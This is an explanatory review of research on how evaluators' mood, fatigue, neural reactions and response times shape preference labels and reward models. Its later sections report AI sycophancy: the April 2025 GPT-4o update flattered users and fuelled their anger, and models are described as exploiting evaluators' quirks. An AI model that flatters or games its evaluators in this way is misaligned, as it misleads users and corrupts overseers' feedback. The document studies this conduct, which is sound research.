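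In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers. They earned a median of \$15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Eighty-seven percent said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Inadequate training and too little time could make labels worse even if workers' moods didn't change. The survey doesn't separate out workers who compare chatbot answers.

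A few accounts describe work closer to preference labelling. Briefly's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google's AI to seem smart* summarises a Guardian investigation that includes Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who rated material produced by Google's Gemini, some of it violent or sexually explicit. Sawyer described anxiety and panic attacks from the pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day in about ten minutes each. Google hires thousands of evaluators through contractors such as GlobalLogic, so many people could share these conditions, but one person's account can't show how many do.

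OpenAI also has people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that these conversations can include sensitive personal information. This makes direct exposure more plausible. However, reading about someone's private troubles doesn't necessarily harm the reader, and Cox's finding doesn't show whether the work affects the labels.

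Companies dispute parts of this account. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, told the news agency AFP that it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous support line (AFP report reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *New Report by AFP*).

Even research on this kind of work can overlook evaluators. *AURA* (2024) interviewed moderators, data annotators and people who test AI systems by provoking harmful output, but it lists only three data annotators among its participants. *Locating Risk* (2025) says that the effects of disturbing content on such workers' wellbeing remain underexplored. None of these studies compared the preference labels of strained and unstrained people.

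### Would strain make people prefer warmth?

The hypothesis is also true only if strain pushes people towards validating replies. In the opening example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect the evaluator who had been reading sad messages since lunch to pick the four warm paragraphs, but that evaluator picked the three practical sentences.

Research on moderators gives some reason to expect evaluators to choose the practical reply. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which moderators reported cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. Savio and colleagues describe compassion fatigue as a reduced ability to empathise or help. They also cite an experiment in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress afterwards. An evaluator in a similar state might find a long, tender reply irritating.

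In the formula, $\delta$ can be positive, negative, or zero on average if strain pushes different evaluators in opposite directions. There are no data from evaluators that show which it is.

### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and compare most of them with a rival account, in which training makes models warmer by a similar amount on every kind of prompt.

| Prediction | What a test needs |
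|---|---|
| The longer evaluators are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation. | Private records of individual evaluators' labels and exposure |
| The validating pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on factual questions. | Model outputs |
| Models trained with different groups of evaluators, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts. | Model outputs and knowledge of who the evaluators were and how they worked |
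| On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation for each move towards practical help. | Model outputs and a model trained under ordinary conditions |
| When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models offer support more often. | Model outputs and a model trained under ordinary conditions |

The paper marks only the first prediction as impossible to test from outside. In practice, testing the last three also requires information that developers rarely publish. An outsider can measure how two models respond to grief, but can't attribute the difference to working conditions without knowing what those conditions were.

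The second prediction can be tested on any public model. Confirming it would count against the rival account of uniform warmth, but would be only weak evidence for strain. A rested evaluator would also want more comfort in a reply about a death than in one about the boiling point of water, so a model trained on rested evaluators' choices could show the same pattern.

The first prediction is the most informative because it directly concerns evaluators' choices. But a rise in validating choices might also come from new guidelines or a change in the prompts. To rule these out, a researcher would need to compare evaluators with different exposure who judged similar pairs under the same instructions.

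### Other explanations for a warm, validating model

Recent tests of chatbots have found behaviour that resembles the fourth prediction. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to refer people to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same research, Scale AI's DistressBench. In 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified a crisis but didn't refer the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline. The problem was worst in longer conversations, where the models tended to offer empathy instead of a referral.

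Strained evaluators could have produced this behaviour, but so could many other things. Developers may have deliberately made their chatbots empathetic. Training data, system prompts and later safety training also affect how a model responds. Users may see emotional warmth where there is little, and features such as a voice can make a model seem warmer without changing its words. Norms of emotional support differ between cultures, so evaluators in one region may favour a style that evaluators elsewhere would not. Shapira and colleagues suggest an even simpler possibility, that evaluators choose replies that feel supportive of the user, which they could do in any mood.

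Model behaviour also changes over time. Transluce, a research organisation, tested 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Better treatment of evaluators could in principle have contributed to the improvement, but developers also had strong reasons to work on crisis responses directly. The evaluation did not separate these causes.

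### The pilot audit has not been run

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot to test whether the validating pattern can be measured reliably. It would use 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B would answer each prompt five times, giving 3,000 replies. The versions come from the ends of three successive training stages: learning from example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

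Software would then classify the sentences in each reply and count features such as validation and redirection, which means moving towards coping strategies, resources or problem-solving. One measure is

$$\frac{\text{validation moves}+1}{\text{redirection moves}+1}$$

The long condolence reply scores 4 if it contains three validating sentences and no redirection, and the short one scores 1 if it contains one of each. The pilot would succeed in part if the features proved reliable and the gap between distress and neutral prompts differed between versions with a standardised effect above 0.3.

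The paper proposes this pilot, and no results appear to have been published as of December 2026. The Transluce and Scale AI tests cover related behaviour, but neither is the pilot.

Even a clear positive result would be weak evidence about human strain. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tulu's DPO stage and had already helped write Tulu's example answers. If Tulu became more validating after DPO, it might therefore have learned GPT-4o's preferences. If strained evaluators had shaped GPT-4o, their influence could have passed to Tulu without any of them judging its answers, but the pilot couldn't trace it back to them. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a null result wouldn't refute the broader hypothesis.

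The same difficulty can arise in data that people supposedly produced. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. If a researcher linked such a worker's mood to the labels the worker submitted, a chatbot might have chosen those labels.

Developers can't rely on their usual accuracy checks to find a shared bias either. They commonly test a reward model on labels held back from training. If those labels come from the same strained evaluators, a reward model that has learned their shared bias will look more accurate.

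A direct experiment would be more useful. Deliberately distressing evaluators would raise ethical problems, but some already read distressing conversations as part of their job. A developer could randomise whether these evaluators judge a set of evenly matched condolence replies before or after that material. If each evaluator gave one label, about 170 people in each group could detect a 15-point shift 80% of the time. Detecting a 2-point shift that often would take about 9,800 in each group.

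## Can a system learn from evaluators' emotional reactions and response times?

An evaluator who picks the short condolence reply may have winced at the long one or hesitated for half a minute before clicking, but the preference label records only the choice. Some researchers want to train systems on such reactions by converting facial expressions or brain recordings into rewards, or by timing each choice. So far, they have mostly tried this on tasks much simpler than judging a condolence message.

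### From a reaction to a reward

To convert reactions into rewards, researchers record people watching a machine that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They label each moment of the recording with what the machine had just done, and train a classifier, called a decoder, to predict that label from the recording alone. The decoder's predictions can then serve as rewards for a machine that is still learning.

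A camera can record evaluators' reactions. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier projects that trained machines with people's gaze, gestures or facial expressions. According to the paper, some of these projects had to ask people to adjust their expressions deliberately. Someone who smiles on purpose to reward a machine is giving it a rating rather than reacting spontaneously.

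Brain recordings largely avoid this problem. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice an error, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic pattern called an error-related potential.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this pattern to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, some bread, a cereal box or a bottle. The EEG came from an earlier experiment, in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. A small neural network took two seconds of EEG at a time and estimated $p$, the probability that the person had just seen an error. The decoded reward was

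$$r = 1 - p$$

The arm gets a reward of 0.1 if the network estimates a 90% chance that the person saw an error, and 0.9 if it estimates a 10% chance.

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the arm. The sparse reward gave points only for delivering the can and deducted points for collisions. The dense reward added points for staying close to an ideal path the researchers defined in advance. The third version combined the decoded reward with signals about success and collisions. The table shows the results from the last third of training.

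| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Distance from ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Decoded from EEG | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The decoded reward clearly helped, since the arm almost never succeeded without either it or the dense reward. Kim and colleagues call the results of the two rewards "comparable", which is generous given that the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the decoded reward and 54% with the dense one. But success rates varied so much (the standard deviations were about 0.4) that the gap is uncertain too.

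The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, and even weak decoders helped. This makes sense because a decoder's random mistakes, like random flips in preference labels, shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order.

A bigger limitation is that nobody watched this arm. The experiment replayed recordings of people's reactions to a different robot, so a programmed rule presumably decided when to replay a reaction to an error. If so, the decoded reward was a programmed reward with a real decoder's mistakes added. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can learn despite those mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can learn something from brain recordings that its programmers couldn't have written down, such as how much space people like a robot to leave around a bottle.

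### Blood flow and a crashing lander

Santaniello and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they watched the machine in question, using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). A headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes about five to seven seconds to respond.

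The 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or controlled a robot arm, a spacecraft landing between flags, and the game Flappy Bird. Each person did three or four of the six combinations of task and role, for two to five minutes each. When participants only watched, the program played well until a random moment, then started choosing bad actions. The decoders had to distinguish good play from bad, or good play from mediocre and terrible play.

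The researchers scored the decoders with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 (perfect) that combines the share of cases a decoder detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Tested on | Two levels of play | Three levels of play |
|---|---|---|
| New data from people in the training set | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| People the decoder had never seen | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The same unseen people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
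| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The scores in the middle two rows are averages across the six combinations. A decoder with no data from the person it was tested on was useless, and after a short calibration it did only slightly better than guessing when there were two levels. Decoders built for one person scored higher, at 0.79 and 0.75, but none of them worked on anyone else.

Even the better scores may be too high. The decoders used windows of five to seven seconds that started one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If overlapping windows ended up in both the training and test sets, the decoders could have succeeded partly by recognising near copies.

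Santaniello and colleagues haven't yet used these signals to train a machine. They present the study as a first step.

### Tasks with an obvious right outcome

A decoder learns from recordings with correct labels. The researchers in both projects could supply these labels because they knew when the machine had failed, such as when the spacecraft crashed or the arm threw the can across the table. Nobody can supply such labels for two condolence replies that are both decent.

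A developer could train a decoder on evaluators' own choices instead, but it would learn to predict the button they were about to press. The decoder might still add some detail by showing which sentence an evaluator disliked. EEG responds quickly enough for this, though evaluators would have to read the text in a controlled way. fNIRS is slower because it measures blood flow, and someone reading four words a second would be 20 to 28 words further on by the time their blood flow responded.

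Evaluators can also be mistaken. If an error-related potential appears when people *perceive* an error, someone who believes that 0.999… is less than 1 could produce one while reading the correct answer. The reward would then be wrong even if the decoder worked perfectly.

Recordings have an advantage over preference labels because they include the moments before the evaluator reads a sentence. An irritable mood that lasts all afternoon affects the recording both before and after a sneering sentence, so comparing the two mostly removes the mood and leaves the integral affect, the feeling that the sentence itself caused. Fatigue and boredom could still weaken the reaction. Some of Santaniello and colleagues' participants described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", and the researchers suspect that the boredom lowered the decoders' scores.

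Recording the emotional reactions of thousands of evaluators this way would be expensive, and there may also be limits on monitoring workers' emotions. Response times cost almost nothing to collect, because labelling software can already record them.

### Why clear preferences are quick

People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough to choose it.

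Let $g$ be the score gap between answers A and B. After time $t$, the accumulated evidence is

$$W(t) = g\,t + N(t)$$

The first term is the drift, which moves the evidence steadily towards the better answer. The second is random noise, which is as likely to push the evidence up as down. The evaluator picks A if the evidence reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. A large gap moves the evidence to a boundary quickly, and usually to the right one. With a gap of 0, only the noise moves the evidence to a boundary, which takes longer.

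Write $Y = 1$ if the evaluator picks A and $Y = -1$ if they pick B, and let $T$ be the time they take. At the moment of choice, the evidence is exactly at a boundary, so it equals $Y$:

$$Y = g\,T + N(T)$$

Now average over many evaluators judging the same pair. The noise averages to zero, even though each person stops at a different time, because nobody can stop in a way that makes fair noise favour one side. That leaves

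$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = g\,\mathbb{E}[T], \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The score gap is the mean choice divided by the mean time. For a gap of 1, evaluators pick A in 88% of comparisons, so the mean choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The mean time is also 0.76 in the model's units, so the ratio is 1.

If we ignore response times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the gap doubled, so a gap of 1 gives 88% here instead of 73%. Moving the boundaries to ±½ would remove the doubling.

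Response times are most useful when nearly all evaluators agree. With a gap of 3, about 25 of 10,000 evaluators would pick the worse answer, and with a gap of 4, about three would. A developer with a hundred labels couldn't distinguish the two gaps from the choices alone, but the mean response times would be 0.33 and 0.25.

### Getting a gap from one judgement per pair

Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair, so a developer can't average the times for that pair and has to estimate the mean time from similar pairs. Any error in this estimate causes an error in the gap. If the true mean time is 0.76 and the developer estimates 0.9, dividing by the estimate gives a gap of 0.85 instead of 1.

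Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that mostly cancels such mistakes. It uses a rough first guess at the gap, $\tilde g$, which can come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and an estimate of the mean time, $\hat t$. Training then chooses $g$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(Y - (T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde g - g\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

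The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual and estimated times. In the example with $\hat t = 0.9$, the loss recovers a gap of exactly 1 if the first guess was 1, and 0.97 if it was 0.8. The recovered gap is wrong only if both estimates are wrong, and its error is then roughly the product of their errors.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of reward models, the error of choice-only training grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while their method's error grows much more slowly. In tests with 2,000 comparisons, their method's squared error was lower than that of choice-only training by about 30% at the narrowest boundaries they tried and about 50% at the widest.

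But all the response times came from simulations of the drift-diffusion model. Even the most realistic test, which used a public collection of AI-generated images, took its scores from a computer program and simulated both the choices and the response times. The method works if people behave like the model, but these tests can't show whether they do.

### What fatigue does to the clock

The recorded time also includes reading, moving the mouse and being distracted. If tiredness adds 0.5 to every response time and changes nothing else, a true gap of 1 still gives a mean choice of 0.76, but the mean time rises from 0.76 to 1.26. The estimated gap then falls from 1 to 0.76/1.26, or about 0.60.

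The loss above doesn't fix this. Sawarni and colleagues argue in an appendix that a small error in the assumed delay has only a tiny effect, but their loss tolerates errors in the estimated mean time, and here the recorded times themselves are too long. The loss gives 0.60 if the developer estimates the mean time from those same recorded times, and 0.34 if they calculate it from the first guess at the gap.

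Tiredness could also have other effects. It might weaken the evidence, so that the evaluator notices less of the difference between the answers. Or it might make them less cautious, so that they click after gathering half as much evidence. The table shows what the simple ratio gives in each case when the true gap is 1.

| Effect of fatigue | Picks the better answer | Mean time | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
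| None | 88% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Adds a delay of 0.5 | 88% | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Halves the evidence | 73% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Halves the caution | 73% | 0.23 | 2.00 |

The careless evaluator in the last row makes more mistakes than the rested one, yet appears to have a preference twice as strong. This matters because people often speed up as they label. Students labelling Setswana tweets more than halved their time per tweet, which would have more than doubled the ratio if their choices had stayed the same.

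Developers can still learn something about fatigue from response times that they can't learn from choices. The last two rows have the same share of correct choices but very different times, so a developer could distinguish an evaluator who has stopped being careful from one who finds the answers hard to tell apart. But an evaluator with half the evidence looks the same as a rested evaluator judging a pair with a true gap of 0.5. If fatigue mainly makes people notice less, developers can't detect it from response times without repeated pairs or a record of evaluators' hours.

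Reading is probably a bigger problem than fatigue. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces had 409 words in total, which would take about 100 seconds to read at four words a second. When reading takes nine times as long as deciding, the simple ratio makes the gap between two answers ten times too small. It also shrinks the gaps between long answers more than the gaps between short ones. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may depend on the text in language tasks.

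### When evaluators want different things

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to deal with disagreement between anonymous evaluators. Suppose three people prefer B by 0.4 and a fourth prefers A by 2. On average, the group prefers A by 0.2. But if each person judged the pair many times, B would win 52% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry model would put B slightly ahead, because votes don't record how strongly each person prefers an option.

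Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't help, since it also puts B ahead. Echenique and colleagues instead derive a weight for each judgement from its response time, with fast choices counting for much more than slow ones. They prove that the weighted average of the choices recovers the group's average preference, even if each person judges only one pair and the judgements are anonymous.

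The proof assumes everyone is equally cautious, so an evaluator who rushes through the last hour of a shift would gain influence over the result, and one who reads slowly and carefully would lose it. Echenique and colleagues list differences in caution, across people or over time, as a limitation.

They tested the method on real choices and response times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. The researchers compared the direction of the estimated preferences, meaning how people trade money against delay, with the average of separate estimates for each person. Their method reached a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone, which reduced the error from 6 or 7 degrees to about 4. The improvement was small because choices alone already gave nearly the right answer.

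Sun and colleagues found a larger benefit in a dataset of 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. Given 16 of a new person's choices, their model predicted the person's other choices with 63.1% accuracy, or 70.5% when it also had the response times. With only four choices, the gain was about 2 percentage points. In their simulations, response times also improved accuracy a lot for unfamiliar kinds of people but slightly reduced it for familiar ones.

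In both datasets the options take a moment to understand. Someone choosing between two snacks can spend most of the recorded time deciding.

### Comparing times only with similar times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, relying only on the assumption that, among similar judgements, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't require an exact formula for response times.

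The method groups comparisons, for example by evaluator, so that one person's times aren't ranked against those of a naturally faster person. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster comparisons a larger gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. It always ranks an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 last, which trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.

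Suppose an evaluator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the reward model gives them gaps of $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability it assigns to the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

If the gap is 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the formula gives a probability of 42%. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 17%, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

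Ranking response times within a group solves part of the fatigue problem, because the order stays the same if tiredness adds half a second to every time or doubles them all. But if a group mixes an evaluator's morning and evening work, the evening choices may look weaker just because they were slower. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that responses could be grouped by labelling session, which would keep most morning and evening work apart. But smaller groups leave fewer times to compare, and a person can tire within a single session.

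With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on real judgements from 227 people in MultiPref. They grouped the judgements by evaluator and allowed for text length, but the response times were not useful.

| Study | What people judged | Response times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Images (simulated choices) | Simulated | Lower error than choices alone |
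| Kaufmann and colleagues | Artificial items (simulated choices) | Simulated | Same accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data |
| Sun and colleagues | Snacks | Real | Accuracy on new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or later | Real | Error in direction fell from 6 or 7 degrees to about 4 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | AI answers | Real | No useful signal |

The failure on MultiPref may have occurred because the recorded time mostly reflects work other than choosing. Its evaluators also had to record how strong their preference was, rate several qualities and justify their choice. A dataset where people only read and click would be a fairer test.

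The same experiment shows that the method can work on real data with a better measure of preference strength. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of the four evaluators agreed, the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. Using evaluators' own ratings of their preferences as clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. For AI answers, agreement among several evaluators has so far worked better than one evaluator's response time.

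### Pleased because flattered

Even a perfect measurement of an evaluator's immediate reaction may not show which answer serves her better. Suppose a user writes that she is furious with her sister over a forgotten birthday and is about to send her a long, angry message. One answer tells her she has every right to be angry and offers to make the message stronger. The other suggests waiting until tomorrow. She would probably enjoy the first answer more, and if she chose it, she would choose it quickly. A system that learned from her facial expression, brain activity and response time could therefore favour the answer she may later regret.

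Rewarding pleasant feelings in this way can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make their answers look better without improving them. In this example, the quirk is that people like to be agreed with.

Preference labels already contain some of this bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that, in human preference data, answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. They distinguish this from their own hypothesis about strained evaluators, because a rested and cheerful evaluator can also prefer to be agreed with. Better working conditions therefore wouldn't remove this preference for agreement.

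The risk is probably greatest when the evaluator is also the person being flattered. When a stranger writes about her sister, an evaluator comparing the replies has less at stake than the stranger does. Users who press a thumbs-up button are always judging replies to their own messages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up is a crude record of an emotional reaction, and giving it too much weight can make a model behave badly, as OpenAI found. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

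OpenAI had wanted to make the model's personality feel more intuitive. It admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that immediate thumbs-up signals influenced training too much.

This is the clearest real case of momentary approval making a widely used model worse, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The explanation comes from the company, which also changed the model's personality in the same update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. The feedback also came from users, and paid evaluators might not have had the same effect.

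OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the example of the two sisters, that would mean asking the user a week later. Asking later is better, but fewer people would respond, and she might not remember which answer she was grateful for.

### A few delightful answers can be enough

Shapira and colleagues found that training gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so it can make sycophancy more common even if people usually prefer honest answers.

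Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it in half of its answers and corrects it in the other half. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the answers that agree, 90% are clumsy and score 0, while 10% are charming enough to score 3. The answers that agree therefore average 0.3, which is lower than the average for corrections.

As before, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$. With a heavy drift penalty of $\tau = 5$, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 49.5%. With $\tau = 1$, the charming answers count for about 20 times as much as the clumsy ones, and agreement rises to 64%. With $\tau = 0.1$, the model almost always gives a charming answer that agrees.

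A reward based on emotional reactions could worsen sycophancy if flattery sometimes produces intense pleasure while correction produces mild satisfaction at best. Methods that learn the strength of preferences would then give the most flattering answers the highest scores, even when they work as intended. A Bradley–Terry model that records only wins and losses is less sensitive to a few evaluators' intense reactions. Researchers haven't tested whether response-time or brain-based rewards increase sycophancy.

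Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough that training doesn't make agreement more common than before. In the example with $\tau = 1$, a penalty of about 0.57 would keep agreement at 50%.

The penalty is meant for prompts where the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. A developer can check that 0.999… equals 1 and penalise answers that deny it. It is much harder to know whether a grieving user's relief after reading four warm paragraphs means that the answer helped her or only that it was pleasant to read.

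## How should a reward model use an evaluator's state, and which state should count?

Suppose a developer knows which evaluators were calm and which were distressed when they judged replies to the grieving user. The developer could ignore this information, give the distressed evaluators' labels less weight, reorganise the work so that fewer evaluators become distressed, correct for distress statistically, or train a reward model that takes the evaluator's state as an input. The choice may change the reply that the trained model writes.

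### One prompt, three replies

Besides the long, warm reply A and the short, practical reply B, imagine a reply C that opens with two warm sentences and then gives the advice. These are invented scores from calm and distressed evaluators:

| Reply | Calm | Distressed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (long and warm) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (short and practical) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C (some of each) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

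Calm evaluators like A best and distressed evaluators like B best, but C has the highest average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels from the two groups also puts C first, by about 0.4.

C may be a sensible choice, since it is a close second for everyone. But it ranks first only because enough of the labels happened to come from distressed evaluators. If fewer than about a quarter had, the same model would rank A first, so a new shift schedule could change the winner. A developer who ignores state is therefore assuming that the current mix of states among evaluators is the right one to learn from.

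### What the other options assume

Giving distressed evaluators' labels less weight makes sense if calm judgement is the target, but the developer still has to choose the weight. Halving the weight leaves C in first place, and A wins only if the weight falls below about a third. Dropping the labels altogether also discards whatever distressed evaluators noticed correctly.

A developer can change schedules without recording anyone's mood, by putting emotional conversations early in a shift, adding breaks, or rotating people between tasks. These changes may be worth making for the evaluators' sake anyway, but the benefit to the labels is less certain, because the Swedish nurses' ratings barely changed over an ordinary shift. If only calm people judge emotional conversations, the developer also won't learn what distressed people would have chosen.

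A statistical adjustment estimates the effect of an evaluator's state and subtracts it from the scores. For example, if distress increases the shorter reply's lead over the longer one by 0.5, the developer subtracts 0.5 from that lead in distressed evaluators' scores. This works if distress has a similar effect on all pairs, and if calm and distressed evaluators judged comparable pairs. It also assumes that the calm score is the correct one.

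The most flexible option is to fit a reward model with the state-dependent scores from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, $r(x,y,s)$. Training uses the usual loss, with $s$ set to the state the evaluator was in. After training, the developer has to choose a value of $s$ whenever the model scores a reply. In the example, "calm" selects A, "distressed" selects B, and averaging the two selects C. The developer could also try to match $s$ to the user's state.

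It also needs more data. For an evenly split pair with half the labels from each state, estimating how much the state changes the gap takes four times as many labels as estimating the average gap with the same precision. This is because each state's estimate uses only half the labels, and the difference between the two estimates includes the errors of both.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions older economic models in which the value of an option depends on a person's physical or emotional condition. But no one seems to have published results from a reward model trained on both people's preference labels and their measured moods.

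### Choosing evaluators by mood

A developer could also use mood to decide who should judge each item. In a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a system that picks an evaluator for each item based on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue.

The evaluators were all simulated, in three groups of 30. They classified items from five standard datasets, including wines, handwritten digits and passengers on the Titanic, rather than comparing chatbot answers. On a mood scale from 1 to 10, an evaluator's accuracy rose by 6% for each point above that evaluator's average and fell by 6% for each point below it. Mortágua based this figure on research linking happiness to productivity in other kinds of work and lowered it because productivity includes speed as well as accuracy.

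Mortágua found no measurements of how much fatigue affects this kind of work, and so tested two plausible values for the drop in accuracy, 2% and 4%. The drop applies once someone has labelled 50 items within two consecutive work periods, and again for every 20 items after that.

The system obtained 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy when the fatigue effect was smaller, and 42% more when it was larger. The models trained on those labels improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%. Mortágua says the advantage was expected, because the system used the same factors that determined the simulated evaluators' performance. The results therefore show what such a system could achieve if mood and fatigue had these effects, but they are not evidence that the effects exist.

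Even within the simulation, much of the benefit may have come from not overworking the best evaluators. Each work period had 204 items. If a system chose the same accurate person for two periods, that person would label 408 items and lose 36% of their accuracy to fatigue, even at the milder rate. Rotating the work among the nine most accurate evaluators would keep each of them under 50 items, without asking how they felt. The thesis doesn't test a rotation like this, so it can't show how much knowing evaluators' moods would add.

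### Did her mood change what she wanted, or cause a mistake?

Suppose an evaluator always picks reply A when she is calm and reply B when she is distressed. Distress may change what she thinks a good reply is, or it may make her choose badly while she still thinks A is better. A developer who wants to correct mistakes but respect preferences needs to know which it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why choices alone can't answer this. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. The evaluator's behaviour fits both explanations:

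$$\pi = p_{\text{rational}}(R_{\text{changes with mood}}) = p_{\text{changes with mood}}(R_{\text{fixed}})$$

Both predict the same choice in every situation, so no number of labels could distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix, where a switch changes a person's behaviour and nothing else. They were thinking of manipulation, such as advertising or drugs, but the switch could also be a mood.

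The problem extends beyond moods. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, an evaluator who always picks the better reply could want the worse one and fail to pick it every time.

That explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule it out. A sensible explanation describes what someone wants and how they pursue it. Reversing both produces the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. An even simpler explanation is that people want to do whatever they do, so every misclick counts as what the person wanted. A realistic account of someone's biases needs far more detail. They argue this last point informally rather than proving it, and their formal results assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity.

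People nevertheless constantly recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A developer can use such assumptions too. If we assume that an evaluator comparing two explanations of 0.999… wants to pick the correct one, then picking the wrong one in a bad mood is a mistake. It's harder to find an equally safe assumption about condolence replies.

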